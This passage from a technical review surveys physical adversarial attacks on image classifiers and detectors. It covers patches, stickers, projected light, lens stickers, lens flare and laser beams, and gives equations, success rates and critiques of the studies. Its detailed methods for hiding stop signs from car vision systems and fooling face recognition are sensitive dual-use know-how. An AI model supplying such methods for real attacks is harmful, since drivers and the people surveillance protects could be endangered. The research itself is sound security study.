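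Simple arithmetic helps explain how a small patch can have as much total effect as a faint change to the whole image, provided its pixels move in the right directions. In the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, changing each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction shifts a weighted sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. A patch that covers 5% of the inputs and moves each by half the full range shifts the sum by $0.05 \times 0.5 \times mn = 0.025\,mn$, the same as changing the whole image with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.025, or about 6 levels out of 255. A pasted photograph of a toaster also changes many pixels strongly, but not in directions optimised to shift the sum. A real network is not a single weighted sum, so this shows only that the effect is possible.

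Brown and colleagues suggested that patches work because of how classifiers are trained. An ImageNet photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so a network must learn to pick out the most salient item. A patch would then determine the network's output by being more salient to it than any real object.

Karmon and colleagues tested this idea with gradients. For 2,800 patched images, they computed which pixels would have to change, and by how much, to undo the error. If the patch dominated the network's decision, most of the change should fall on the patch. They searched each image for the 42 by 42 window with the most change and checked whether it overlapped the patch. The window overlapped the patch in under 1% of cases when they measured change by the largest change to any pixel. When they used total change instead, it overlapped in about 5% of cases for patches with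 ordinary pixel values and in under 0.2% for the others. A randomly placed window would overlap a corner patch about 2.7% of the time, so the gradients gave almost no indication of where the patch was.

This counts against the simplest version of the salience explanation but does not refute it. A gradient shows where a further small change would affect the scores, but the current scores may have come from elsewhere. The patch did cause the errors, since the network had labelled the photographs correctly without it.

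Eykholt and colleagues hypothesized instead that objects have weak regions and that a sticker works best on top of one. Their bars, placed on such regions, worked at 15 positions, against 10 for the lettering. But the bars also had a different shape, and the team had enlarged them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of placement. Weak regions also cannot explain why patches work without touching the object. In December 2025, Ji, Hu and colleagues wrote in *The Outline of Deception* that adversarial perturbations still had no widely accepted explanation.

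### Making patches look ordinary

People are likely to notice a bright, scrambled square and remove it. *Adversarial Patch* argued that this may not matter, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and anyone who notices the sticker may take it for art. But a patch on a road sign has to stay up for days in view of drivers, and from 2020 researchers looked for patterns that people would ignore.

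Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, borrowed from neural style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the texture of another. Their method, AdvCam, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (\mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_m) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

The style loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ compares the attacked region with a reference picture, such as one of rust or snow. It measures which visual features tend to occur together, regardless of where. The content loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ keeps the original object recognisable, $\mathcal{L}_m$ keeps the pattern smooth, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attack. A larger $\lambda$ raised the success rate by up to 20% but made the appearance somewhat worse. Enlarging the region from 40 by 40 to 120 by 120 pixels raised the success rate by up to 40%.

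The team showed altered images to 130 people, who judged AdvCam's images "natural and realistic" 80.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% for patches made with the method of Brown and colleagues and 77.3% for a faint digital perturbation. The participants saw no unaltered photographs, so the study does not show how often people call an ordinary picture natural. They also judged digital images, not printed signs.

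AdvCam succeeded on 122 of 150 digital images, compared with 101 for the ordinary patch, so it was not obviously weaker. But the team let AdvCam alter the main object region, while the patch was limited to a circle inside it. AdvCam was also less general, because the attacker must compute a new pattern for each scene and choose the region and style by hand. For the physical tests, the team took 20 photographs of each print at various distances and angles, but they published examples of successes and no success rates.

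### Ordinary stickers in chosen places

Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, used ready-made cartoon stickers instead of computing a pattern, and chose only where on a face to put one and at what angle. A shop-bought sticker has no printing error, and the attacker needs no gradients. The search sends candidate placements to the face recognition system and keeps those with the best scores. It then tries new placements, some close to the good ones and some formed by combining existing candidates.

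The team tried every allowed sticker position on 2,000 faces. On about 97% of the faces where any position worked, the successful positions formed clusters, and the search relies on this pattern. The clustering fits the idea of weak regions, at least for faces. In practice, it also means that a sticker placed slightly off target usually still works.

With the best of three stickers, the attack made FaceNet, a well-known face recognition network, misidentify 76.3% of faces from a standard collection, using about 480 queries per face. Two other networks misidentified 64.1% and 69.8%. An exhaustive search over positions and 30 angles, at over 11,000 queries per face, raised these figures by only three or four percentage points. This sticker therefore failed at every position and angle tried on between a fifth and a third of the faces, depending on the network, though an attacker could also try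 changing the pattern. Impersonation was harder, succeeding at most 51% of the time even though the target was always the person the network already ranked second.

In the physical test, volunteers wore the stickers and turned their heads in front of a camera. FaceNet misidentified them in 93% to 98% of video frames, and the other two networks in 82% to 91%. These rates exceed the digital ones because they count frames rather than faces, and the paper reports them only for some of the volunteers. When the team ignored the curve of the cheek in placing the stickers, the rates fell to between 33% and 60%.

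The same method fooled a YOLO traffic-sign detector on 83.5% of digital test images. The paper also shows examples of the attack on two real signs, at about 1 and 3 metres.

### Flowers and borders

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues let the attacker design the patch, but only as a picture of a flower. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real ones. The trained generator turns a list of 128 random numbers $z$ into a picture of a flower. The attacker pastes this flower onto photographs and uses the classifier's gradient to adjust $z$ instead of the pixels. The generator itself stays unchanged, so every candidate still looks roughly like a flower.

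Doan and colleagues report targeted success above 95% on ImageNet. A flower patch found with 100 photographs worked across the validation set of 50,000, even when placed in a corner of the image. They also demonstrated the flower patches in the physical world with videos. Restricting the search to flowers excludes most possible patterns, including many stronger ones. Without that restriction, their method produced noisy-looking patches that covered only 2% of the image and beat earlier patches by up to 44%.

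Ji and colleagues' TSEP-Attack disguises the patch by changing only a ring around the edge of a traffic sign, because drivers look at the number or symbol in the middle. Segmentation software finds the sign's outline, and a generator network fills the ring, which covers under 10% of the image on average. Penalties keep the ring's colour and texture close to those of the surrounding sign. In digital tests on Chinese signs, the attack had success rates of 80% to 92% against four classifiers. Each figure is the best result from 100 rounds of training.

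For the physical test, the team took the altered signs that had transferred best in the digital tests, printed them on A4 paper, and photographed them in daylight from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and up to 15 degrees to either side. Any wrong label counted as a success. The classifier used to compute the patches mislabelled 78.3% of the photographs, and the other three mislabelled 43% to 52%.

The attack succeeded less often at greater distances, a particular problem for a thin ring. The ring's width was 4% of the image's shorter side, or about 5 pixels at the classifiers' resolution of 128 by 128. When a distant sign spans only 32 pixels, the ring is little more than one pixel wide and most of its detail averages out. A wider ring worked better but covered more of the sign's content. The team assessed stealth with image-similarity formulas, not human observers, and the ordinary square patch scored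 better than the ring on one of the main measures.

### Patches against detectors

Patches that people carry or wear are meant instead to stop a detector from reporting the person at all. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), by Thys and colleagues, introduced the best-known version, a printed square that a person holds in front of the body. People vary far more in appearance than stop signs do, so the patch has to work on many bodies and clothes. Later versions put the pattern on T-shirts, where it must also work when the cloth folds. The six-camera comparison described earlier shows how much their success can depend on the camera.

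Detectors also differ widely in design, so a patch computed for one may do little to another. In April 2026, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, addressed this with AdvAD, which computes one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines how well a detector finds objects and how well it labels them. A lower score means a stronger attack. On MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the results included:

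| Patch placed on the objects | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Best earlier patch, computed on YOLOv5 only | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

SSD is the only detector in the table that wasn't used to compute AdvAD. AdvAD lowered SSD's score by 20 points more than a plain white patch did, and by about 5 points more than the earlier patch did. Attacking two detectors at once weakened the patch only slightly. On a second dataset, the earlier patch was slightly better against YOLOv5, lowering the score to 18.6 compared with 19.2 for AdvAD, but AdvAD was better against the other two detectors.

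Zhu and colleagues present the automatic weighting of the two detectors as a main contribution, but removing it changed the scores by less than half a point. Most of the gain must come from something else, probably simply from using a second detector. They also put printed patches on vehicles outdoors and tested them on people indoors. They describe high success rates in these scenes, but as evidence they published only photographs, without counts of successes and failures.

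## Patterns cast by projectors, 2018 to 2021

Someone has to go to an object to attach a sticker, but a projector can change the object's appearance from a distance. The attacker needs a line of sight, can switch the pattern on for a few seconds, and leaves nothing behind. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) argued in *SLAP* that a sticker on a stop sign affects every car that passes, so people would soon notice that cars were not stopping there, whereas an attacker with a projector can time the attack to target one car.

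Projecting a pattern gives an attacker a much smaller choice of colours than printing one. Ink covers the surface beneath it, but a projector can only add to the light the surface already reflects. Projecting black means projecting no light, so an attacker cannot darken a bright area. The surface also filters the added light. Red paint absorbs most green and blue light, so most patterns projected onto the red part of a stop sign appear as shades of red.

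### A single square of light

In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) searched for patterns using a real projector and camera, so they did not have to predict their effect. They fixed a printed picture of a horse to a wall. The picture came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. They projected a black grid of 32 by 32 pixels onto the picture, with one coloured pixel that lit up a visible square. Five numbers describe such a pattern, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour.

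They chose the numbers with differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly modifies the better ones. They projected each candidate, photographed the result and ran the photograph through a classifier. This method needs no gradient, and the photograph automatically includes every physical effect between the lamp and the pixel values. The classifier's probability for "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. With a toy car in place of the print, the probability for "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and "truck" became the top label at 57%.

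They then tested one toy for each of the ten classes and added two controls, plain white light and a white field with a randomly placed coloured square. Four toys (the automobile, bird, horse and ship) kept a probability of about 100% throughout. These are the average probabilities of the correct class for the other six:

| Toy | Room light only | Plain white light | Random square | Square found by the search |
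|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Cat | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Deer | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Dog | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Frog | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Truck | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Nichols and Jasper count six of the ten classes as disrupted, although the truck still averaged 83%. Plain white light caused nearly all of the disruption. The averages for the search include every candidate pattern it tried, so they understate the effect of its best one. Even so, only the results for the dog give much evidence that the choice of pattern mattered.

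Even without an attack, moving or turning a toy changed the classifier's score a great deal, so the team positioned each toy to get the highest score they could and then recorded the baseline. Almost any later change to the scene would therefore tend to lower the score.

An attacker who will accept any wrong label can exploit this fragility. In *Adversarial Color Projection*, Hu, Shi and Tian (2022) projected a single flat colour, chosen by a black-box search, onto objects and reported success rates of 100% indoors and 82% outdoors.

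### Correcting the colours

To compute a detailed pattern with gradients, an attacker has to predict what the camera will record for any image sent to the projector. Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, projected a set of colours onto a white background, photographed them, and fitted one function that converts the colour wanted in the photograph into the colour to project. They applied the same simple correction everywhere on the face.

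Volunteers sat in a room with fixed lighting while a projector cast patterns on their faces. Of 25 who tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson, 23 succeeded against FaceNet and 21 against SphereFace, another open-source network. Fifteen succeeded against a commercial system, using patterns computed on FaceNet. The scoring favored the attacker, because each volunteer moved naturally for about 30 seconds and one matching frame counted as success.

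Some attempts failed because strong room light overpowered the projection or the projector was out of focus. Others failed because the pattern covered so much of the face that the software no longer detected a face.

### The projector-camera model

One correction for the whole scene ignores the fact that different surfaces reflect light differently. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, modelled each pixel separately. Their attack, OPAD, rests on the equation

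$$g = V\,\mathcal{M}(f) + b$$

Here $f$ is the image sent to the projector, with a value from 0 to 1 for each colour at each pixel, and $g$ is the image the camera records. The other terms describe what happens in between:

- $\mathcal{M}$ is the projector's radiometric response, the amount of light it emits for each input value. Doubling the input does not double the light. The response belongs to the projector and is the same for every scene.
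- $V$ holds a 3 by 3 matrix for each pixel. The matrix gives the amounts by which the projector's red, green and blue light raise the red, green and blue values in the photograph, so it captures the colour of the surface at that point.
- $b$ is the contribution of all other light, such as daylight or room lamps.

Six photographs are enough to measure these terms. The team photographed the scene under uniform grey light from the projector, then again with only the red channel raised. Subtracting one photograph from the other cancels the background light and the projector's green and blue, which are the same in both, and leaves the surface's response to red light. Two more photographs do the same for green and blue. The team used the last two, one under a brighter grey and one with a pattern that runs through all 256 input levels, to find the projector's response curve.

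A made-up example shows what $V$ means for an attacker. Suppose a patch of red paint has the matrix

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.05 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

Full red light raises the photograph's red value by 0.6, or 153 levels out of 255, while full green light raises the green value by only 0.05, or about 13 levels. On pale grey paint, where the figure is 0.6 for red, green and blue, the attacker could raise each value by 153 levels.

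### Which changes are feasible

OPAD starts from a uniform grey projection $f_0$ instead of darkness. Relative to that baseline the attacker can darken a spot as well as brighten it, by projecting less light there. The attack looks for a change $\eta$ in the recorded image that produces the target label. The change must stay below a chosen size, and it must belong to the feasible set

$$\Omega = \big\{\, V\mathcal{M}(f_0 + \delta) - V\mathcal{M}(f_0) \;:\; 0 \le f_0 + \delta \le 1 \,\big\}$$

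For a single pixel, the projector's possible inputs form a cube with red, green and blue axes. The response $\mathcal{M}$ turns the cube into a rectangular box, and $V$ stretches and slants the box. The projector can produce only the color changes inside this slanted box.

At each step, the program runs an ordinary digital attack such as projected gradient descent. It then works backwards through the model to find the projector image that would produce the desired change, clips any values below 0 or above 1, and works forwards again. When the team skipped this correction in an attack on a cardigan, the computed image contained colours the projector could not produce.

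An attacker can barely change how some surfaces look to the camera. If $V$ is nearly singular, it squashes the box almost into a flat sheet or a line. Gnanasambandam and colleagues give a bright red shirt as an example. Its red value is already close to the maximum the camera can record, so more red light changes little. A shiny apple is also difficult because it reflects the light. Rough surfaces such as fabric are usually easier.

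The paper concludes that OPAD cannot be made unnoticeable. A digital perturbation only has to move the image across the classifier's decision boundary, but a projected one must also be physically feasible, so it may need to be much larger. Blur in the optics also weakens the pattern. The team needed a stronger pattern to make the classifier label a book as a "pretzel" than as a "comic book", but both patterns were visible.

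### Results by object

The main experiment crossed four objects, four target labels, two classifiers and two ways of limiting the perturbation, which makes 64 targeted attacks. Of these, 31 succeeded. The object made far more difference than anything else:

| Object | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Cardigan | 16 of 16 |
| Basketball | 8 of 16 |
| Mug | 4 of 16 |
| Teddy bear | 3 of 16 |

The two classifiers, by comparison, gave 17 and 14 successes out of 32, so the overall rate of 48% depends mostly on which four objects the team chose. Two of the target labels, "poncho" and "wool", are close to a cardigan, but the cardigan was also classified as a "buckler" (a small shield) and a "whiskey jug" every time. The mug was hard to attack, as the theory predicts for a glossy surface. The failures on the teddy bear are harder to explain, because it is soft fabric like the cardigan. The paper attributes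 the failures to a poor response to the projected light, so texture alone does not predict which objects are vulnerable.

A second experiment tested whether the detailed model improved the attack. The team tried to make the classifier assign a book each of 15 randomly chosen labels, once with OPAD and once with the single colour correction of Nguyen and colleagues, keeping everything else the same. OPAD succeeded for 10 of the 15 labels and the simpler method for 3, all of which were among OPAD's 10. The experiment used only one object and one classifier, but it isolates the effect of modelling each pixel.

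The team also projected patterns onto a metal stop sign, which GTSRB-CNN then classified as a speed limit sign. The error persisted when they moved the camera by 30 degrees and when they changed its light sensitivity from ISO 200 to 1600. The attack failed at ISO 3200, where many pixels saturated, and when they zoomed out a long way. These were individual demonstrations, and the team gave no success rate.

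### A network in place of the optical model

OPAD's equation treats each pixel separately, so it leaves out blur and light that bounces between surfaces. The earlier *SPAA* (Huang and Ling, 2020) instead uses a neural network that learns the whole process from examples.

Huang and Ling simulated the projection because measuring the gradient directly would take too many real photographs. A projector image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. An attacker would have to change each value slightly and take a new photograph, so a single optimization step would require 196,608 photographs. Huang and Ling instead projected 500 sample images onto the scene, which took three minutes, and trained a network called PCNet to predict the photograph from the projected image. One part of PCNet models where each projector pixel lands, and another models how the colours change. They also supplied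 a mask of the areas that the projector's light does not reach directly, such as the shadow behind an object. They then connected PCNet to the classifier and computed the gradient through both.

The attack alternates between two aims. If the classifier gives the target label less than 90% probability on the predicted photograph, or if the visible change is still below a set threshold, the program takes a step that strengthens the attack. Otherwise it takes a step that makes the pattern fainter. Demanding 90% leaves a margin for errors in PCNet's predictions. The threshold lets the attacker trade stealth for strength, as the targeted success rates show:

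| Threshold | Inception v3 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.5% | 73.1% | 69.2% | 2.6 to 2.8 |
| 7 | 67.7% | 92.3% | 83.1% | 3.1 to 3.4 |
| 9 | 76.2% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 3.8 to 4.2 |
| 11 | 76.9% | 97.7% | 94.6% | 4.4 to 4.8 |

Each percentage is based on 130 attempts, from 13 scenes and ten target labels. The last column shows a standard measure of how different two colours look to people, averaged over the image.

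For comparison, the team computed a digital attack on a photograph of the scene, then searched for a projector image that would reproduce it. With about the same amount of change as SPAA at a threshold of 7, this method had a success rate of only 20% to 41%, partly because the digital attack required changes inside shadows, where the projector could not produce them. The team also tried Nichols and Jasper's search for a single square, which had no targeted successes on any of the three classifiers, even after they enlarged the square to 41 by 41 projector pixels.

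Huang and Ling's claim that their attack is stealthy is compatible with OPAD's answer about being noticed, although the two seem to conflict. Huang and Ling show, using formulas rather than human observers, that their patterns change the image less than rival attacks of similar strength. Gnanasambandam and colleagues claim that the change cannot shrink below what the optics require, and the table supports this, since the faintest setting lost 25 to 35 percentage points compared with the strongest. Both papers also measure the change from a scene that the projector is already lighting with plain grey. A passer-by would compare the patterned scene with the same scene under ordinary light, and might notice the projector's glow whatever the pattern.

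### When the camera moves

PCNet learns the view of one camera in one position. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *CAPAA* that even small camera movements can weaken such attacks considerably, because part of the pattern may be hidden from the new position or fall outside the picture. They therefore concentrated the pattern on the parts of the object that mattered most to the classifiers, and optimised it against several classifiers together.

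*VIPA* replaces PCNet with a three-dimensional model of the scene, built from photographs taken at 18 positions, and averages the loss over all 18. The team then compared the three methods from 20 new camera positions around each of five scenes:

| Method | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58% | 7% |
| CAPAA | 57% | 19% |
| VIPA | 75% | 32% |

SPAA's targeted rate of 7% is far below the 42% to 98% that Huang and Ling measured from the original camera position, though the classifiers, scenes and target labels were not all the same. In the VIPA team's further test on three new scenes, increasing the number of positions used in the optimization from one to 18 raised the targeted rate from 10% to 51%. This is good evidence that the range of views was the main problem.

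The test distances were short. The camera stood 63 to 75 cm from one object, an envelope. The object also has to stay still from calibration until the end of the attack, because even a slight movement misaligns the pattern. The optimization alone takes 30 to 45 minutes. Dark surfaces reflect too little light for an accurate model.

### Learning the colours of a stop sign

Lovisotto and colleagues worked at road distances. Their attack, SLAP ("short-lived adversarial perturbations"), is a hiding attack, meaning that it aims to make a detector or classifier miss a stop sign.

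It begins with a colour model. The team pointed a webcam at a real stop sign and projected 27 plain colours onto it in turn, using three levels for each of red, green and blue. They took the median of ten frames to remove noise. Between colours they left the projector dark for ten frames, because the camera needed a few frames to adjust. Each measurement gave three colours: that of the surface $c_s$, that of the projected light $c_p$, and the result in the photograph $c_o$. A small neural network $\mathcal{P}$ then learned to predict the result from the other two:

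$$\mathcal{P}(c_s, c_p) \approx c_o$$

This model does for projected light what the non-printability score does for ink. The recording took under two minutes, and the model's error was below 1% per colour channel. Unlike OPAD's model, it depends on the colour of a spot and not on its position, so it is well suited to a flat sign with two colours.

To find the projected image $w$, the program minimises

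$$\mathbb{E}_{t,m}\Big[ J\big(f(t + m \cdot \mathcal{P}(x,w))\big) \Big] + \lambda\, \|\mathcal{P}(x,w) - x\|_p + TV(w)$$

Here $x$ is the picture of the sign and $\mathcal{P}(x,w)$ is its predicted appearance under the projection. The program applies a random change $m$ of size, angle and so on to the sign, then pastes it into a road scene $t$, again using expectation over transformation. $J$ is the probability that the network assigns to "stop sign", or for a detector the sum of that probability over all its boxes. The second term limits how much the sign changes, and the third is total variation. The team also divided the pattern into a coarse grid of 25 by 25 cells so that it would still work from different distances.

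### How ambient light limits the attack

The team ran the indoor tests in a lecture theatre, with an office projector costing about $1,500 placed 2 metres from the sign. At full brightness, the projector cast about 800 lux on the sign (lux is the unit for light falling on a surface). The team used the ceiling lights and a floodlight to vary the ambient light from 120 to 600 lux.

Simple arithmetic shows what the extra light costs the attacker. Suppose the ambient light puts $E_a$ lux on the sign and the projector can add up to $E_p$. A spot of paint that reflects a fraction $\rho$ of the light sends back $\rho E_a$ where the projector is dark and $\rho(E_a + E_p)$ where it is fully on. The greatest ratio between bright and dark that the attacker can create on that paint is therefore

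$$\frac{\rho\,(E_a + E_p)}{\rho\, E_a} = 1 + \frac{E_p}{E_a} = 1 + \frac{800}{E_a}$$

The paint's reflectance cancels out of the contrast ratio for a projected pattern. The true ratio is somewhat lower because a real projector leaks a little light where it should be dark. For a sticker, the ambient light cancels out instead, so a black bar on white keeps the same contrast at noon and at dusk.

The team filmed the sign with an iPhone from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side. They tested YOLOv3, a later version of the YOLO detector, Mask R-CNN, a successor to Faster R-CNN, and the two small sign classifiers. The percentages are shares of video frames in which the network missed the sign, under a pattern computed for that network and that light level:

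| Ambient light | Greatest ratio | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 180 lux | 5.4 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 3.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 440 lux | 2.8 | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

Each figure is based on at least 3,438 frames. Elsewhere the paper gives rates up to 13 percentage points higher for the two small classifiers in the brighter settings, but the decline is the same.

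On a sunny day the ambient light is about 18,000 lux, and the ratio drops to 1.04. Image files store brightness raised to roughly the 1/2.2 power, so at this ratio the attacker can raise a pixel value of 200 by at most about 4 levels. To restore the ratio of 7.7, a projector would have to put 120,000 lux on the sign, 150 times what this one delivered. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that the attack suits ambient light below about 400 lux, which in daytime means dark overcast days or the time around sunrise and sunset.

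OPAD's equation can capture this effect through $V$, even though the background term $b$ cancels when one image is subtracted from another and so does not appear in the feasible set. A camera with automatic exposure shortens its exposure when the background is brighter. The webcam in the SLAP experiments cut its exposure from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux. The same projected light then contributed about a quarter as much to the recorded image, which corresponds to a smaller $V$.

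The ratio limits the attack, but the contrast the attack needs depends on the network. At 440 lux, LISA-CNN missed the sign in 97% of frames and Mask R-CNN missed it in 3%. Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone. LISA-CNN also missed the unaltered sign in some frames, so the attack did not cause all its errors.

At 440 lux, something other than the optimised pattern probably caused most of GTSRB-CNN's errors, perhaps the floodlight or the general change in the sign's colour. The network missed the sign in 43.7% of frames with the pattern computed for it, but also in 40% and 41% with the patterns computed for the two detectors. At 120 lux, those detector patterns had no effect on it. A control with plain white light, like the one Nichols and Jasper used, would have helped to identify the cause.

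### The road test and the commercial service

For the outdoor test, the team set up the sign and projector on a private road shortly before sunset, when ambient light had fallen to 120 lux. They reused the patterns computed indoors. A car approached at 10 to 15 km/h with its headlights on, and a phone inside filmed the sign from 18 metres away until it left the picture at about 7 metres. LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN missed the sign in every frame, and YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN missed it in over 77% of frames.

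The dipped headlights made no noticeable difference, although the team expects that full beams would weaken the attack. Because the reused patterns worked, an attacker could prepare one for each light level in advance. The colour model was built with a webcam and the test used a phone, so the attack tolerated at least one change of camera. Other conditions favoured the attack, as the car moved slowly, the team chose the hour and the projector stood 2 metres in front of the sign.

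To test whether the patterns transferred to a model they had no access to, the team sent frames to Google's commercial image recognition service. They used one frame per second and excluded those taken from beyond 6 metres, where the service missed most unaltered signs. At 120 lux, the service missed the sign in all the frames with patterns computed for YOLOv3 or Mask R-CNN, and in 72% to 77% of those with patterns for the small classifiers. Miss rates ranged from 25% to 72% at 300 lux and from 16% to 24% at 600 lux. The results do not include a miss rate for the unaltered sign within 6 metres, so the projections may not have caused some of the misses in brighter light.

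Patterns made for one of the four known networks worked much less evenly on the other three. At 120 lux, the pattern made for Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7% of frames, but from LISA-CNN in only 15.5% and from GTSRB-CNN in none. The team also found that SLAP evaded a detector of adversarial patches, but that training the sign classifiers on attacked images stopped most of the attacks.

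An attacker would want to stand further away than 2 metres, but projected light spreads out with distance. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated how far away other projectors could be and still put 800 lux on the sign, enough for the attack to succeed consistently at 120 lux of ambient light. A $3,200 model could do it from 7.5 metres, and one costing about $44,000 from 13 metres.

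## Lens stickers, laser beams and flickering light, 2019 to 2024

A projector aimed at a sign changes how the sign looks, and the camera photographs it normally. From 2019, researchers also attacked the way a camera gathers light. A lens cannot focus on something touching it, and stray light bounces between its glass elements. Most sensors record a picture one row at a time and respond to infrared light that people cannot see.

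### Dots on the lens

In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) printed a few coloured dots on transparent film and stuck the film over a camera lens. The same dots appear in every picture, so one sticker has to work on any view of a given object, such as a keyboard.

A dot on the lens is far too close to be in focus. Light from each point in the scene passes through the whole width of the lens opening, and a small dot blocks only part of it, so the dot appears as a large, faint smudge. Below a certain size, a smaller dot makes the smudge fainter but no smaller, so dots can't produce the fine detail that most adversarial perturbations rely on.

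The team modelled the smudge with alpha blending, which mixes two colours in set proportions. A dot of colour $\gamma$ changes the pixel value $x(i,j)$ to

$$(1-\alpha(i,j))\,x(i,j) + \alpha(i,j)\,\gamma, \qquad \alpha(i,j) = \alpha_{\max}\exp\big(-d(i,j)^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance from the smudge's centre divided by its squared radius, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the edge fades. If $\alpha_{\max}$ is 0.3, the colour at the centre is a mix of 70% the original pixel and 30% the dot.

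Li and colleagues started from printed dots rather than computing an ideal perturbation and then trying to print it. They printed 50 dots, photographed a scene with and without each one, and fitted the model to the photographs, which set the dots' radius, opacity and edge. The attack program could change only each dot's position, on a 45 by 45 grid, and its colour, from a set of ten, which makes 20,250 options per dot. The program tried every option for one dot at a time, then fine-tuned the positions with gradients.

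In the physical test, the researchers filmed a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug through stickers with six dots. Across five videos of 1,000 frames each, the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 gave the chosen wrong label in 43% to 61% of frames, averaging 52%, and the correct label in 27%. Digital versions of the dots succeeded on only about a third of ImageNet test photographs, probably because those show many different keyboards and signs, while each video showed a single object. Without the limits on what could be printed, one digital attack on street signs reached 83%, but it needed bright, opaque colours that a transparent sticker cannot produce.

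The attacker needs the classifier's weights, a similar camera for fitting the dots, and access to the victim's lens. Cleaning the lens ends the attack, although the smudges are easy to mistake for dust.

### Ghosts from lens flare

In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) sent light into a camera's lens from a distance. A projector directly between the camera and a sign would hide the sign, so they placed the projector to one side and used lens flare. Some of the light from a bright source reflects between the glass elements in the lens and lands elsewhere on the sensor, where it forms a faint polygon known as a ghost. A lamp produces a ghost of one colour, but a projector can put a small picture inside the ghost.

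The light source, the centre of the image and the ghost lie on a straight line, and for each ghost the ratio of the source's distance from the centre to the ghost's distance is constant. If the ratio is 3 and the source is 600 pixels to the left of the centre, the ghost is 200 pixels to the right. The attacker can therefore work out where to put the projector so that the ghost covers the sign. The projector can be outside the picture.

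Automatic exposure weakened Lovisotto and colleagues' projections in bright surroundings, but it helps this attack. The projector's light makes the camera darken the whole picture, including the real sign. If the ambient light is $I_{env}$ and the projector adds $I$ at the camera, the sign's brightness changes by the factor

$$\frac{I_{env}}{I + I_{env}}$$

With 300 lux of ambient light and 400 lux from the projector, the factor is 0.43, so the sign loses more than half its brightness. The ghost still gets brighter as the projector's power increases.

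Attackers who know only the camera can project a shrunken picture of the sign they want the classifier to report. Against a classifier for eight US signs, this produced the chosen label in 33% of trials at one metre and in none at five. Fewer projector pixels fit inside the ghost at longer range, so the patterns shrank from 32 by 32 pixels to 2 by 2. Attackers who also know the classifier's weights can compute the best pattern for the available pixels, which worked much better.

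For the outdoor tests, the team put the camera on a car bonnet about four metres from the projector. The computed patterns produced the chosen label in 0% of trials at noon, 51% at dusk and 43% at night. Ambient light was not the only limit, because the attack succeeded more often at dusk than at night even though dusk was more than a hundred times brighter. The team had not recalibrated their colour model for outdoor use.

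Man and colleagues assume that the attacker owns a camera of the same type but need not know its lens design. The ghost must cover the sign almost completely, so an attacker would have to track a moving car's camera precisely. A lens hood can block the stray light, but it narrows the camera's view.

### A laser beam with five settings

In *Adversarial Laser Beam* (2021), Duan, Mao and colleagues used handheld laser pointers. Duan had also led the work on AdvCam's disguised patterns. They describe a beam by five numbers: its wavelength (which sets the colour), angle, position, width and intensity. They kept the intensity fixed in their main tests of the other four.

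The search starts from a random beam and repeatedly changes a setting by a random step, keeping the change if the classifier's score for the correct label falls. It needs no gradients. The search often gets stuck, so the program restarts it up to 200 times. Simulated beams caused errors on 95.1% of 1,000 images that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly, with an average of 834 queries. With a single start, the success rate was 72.8%.

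Without any search, one yellow beam in the same place on every image gave an error rate of 58.9%. The beam may not have caused all of those errors, since ResNet-50 mislabels about 22% of ImageNet photographs without a beam, and Duan and colleagues do not report excluding such images from this test. The wrong label often matched the beam's colour. A king snake under a yellow beam was labelled "corn", for example, and other beams made labels such as "candle" and "spotlight" more common.

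For the physical tests, the team used blue, green and red laser pointers of 5 milliwatts each. Indoors, with a banana, a conch and a stop sign against a black background, every attack succeeded. Outdoors, the success rate on a stop sign was 77.43%. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the team did not report how many photographs they took.

### Why fewer settings make an attack easier to build

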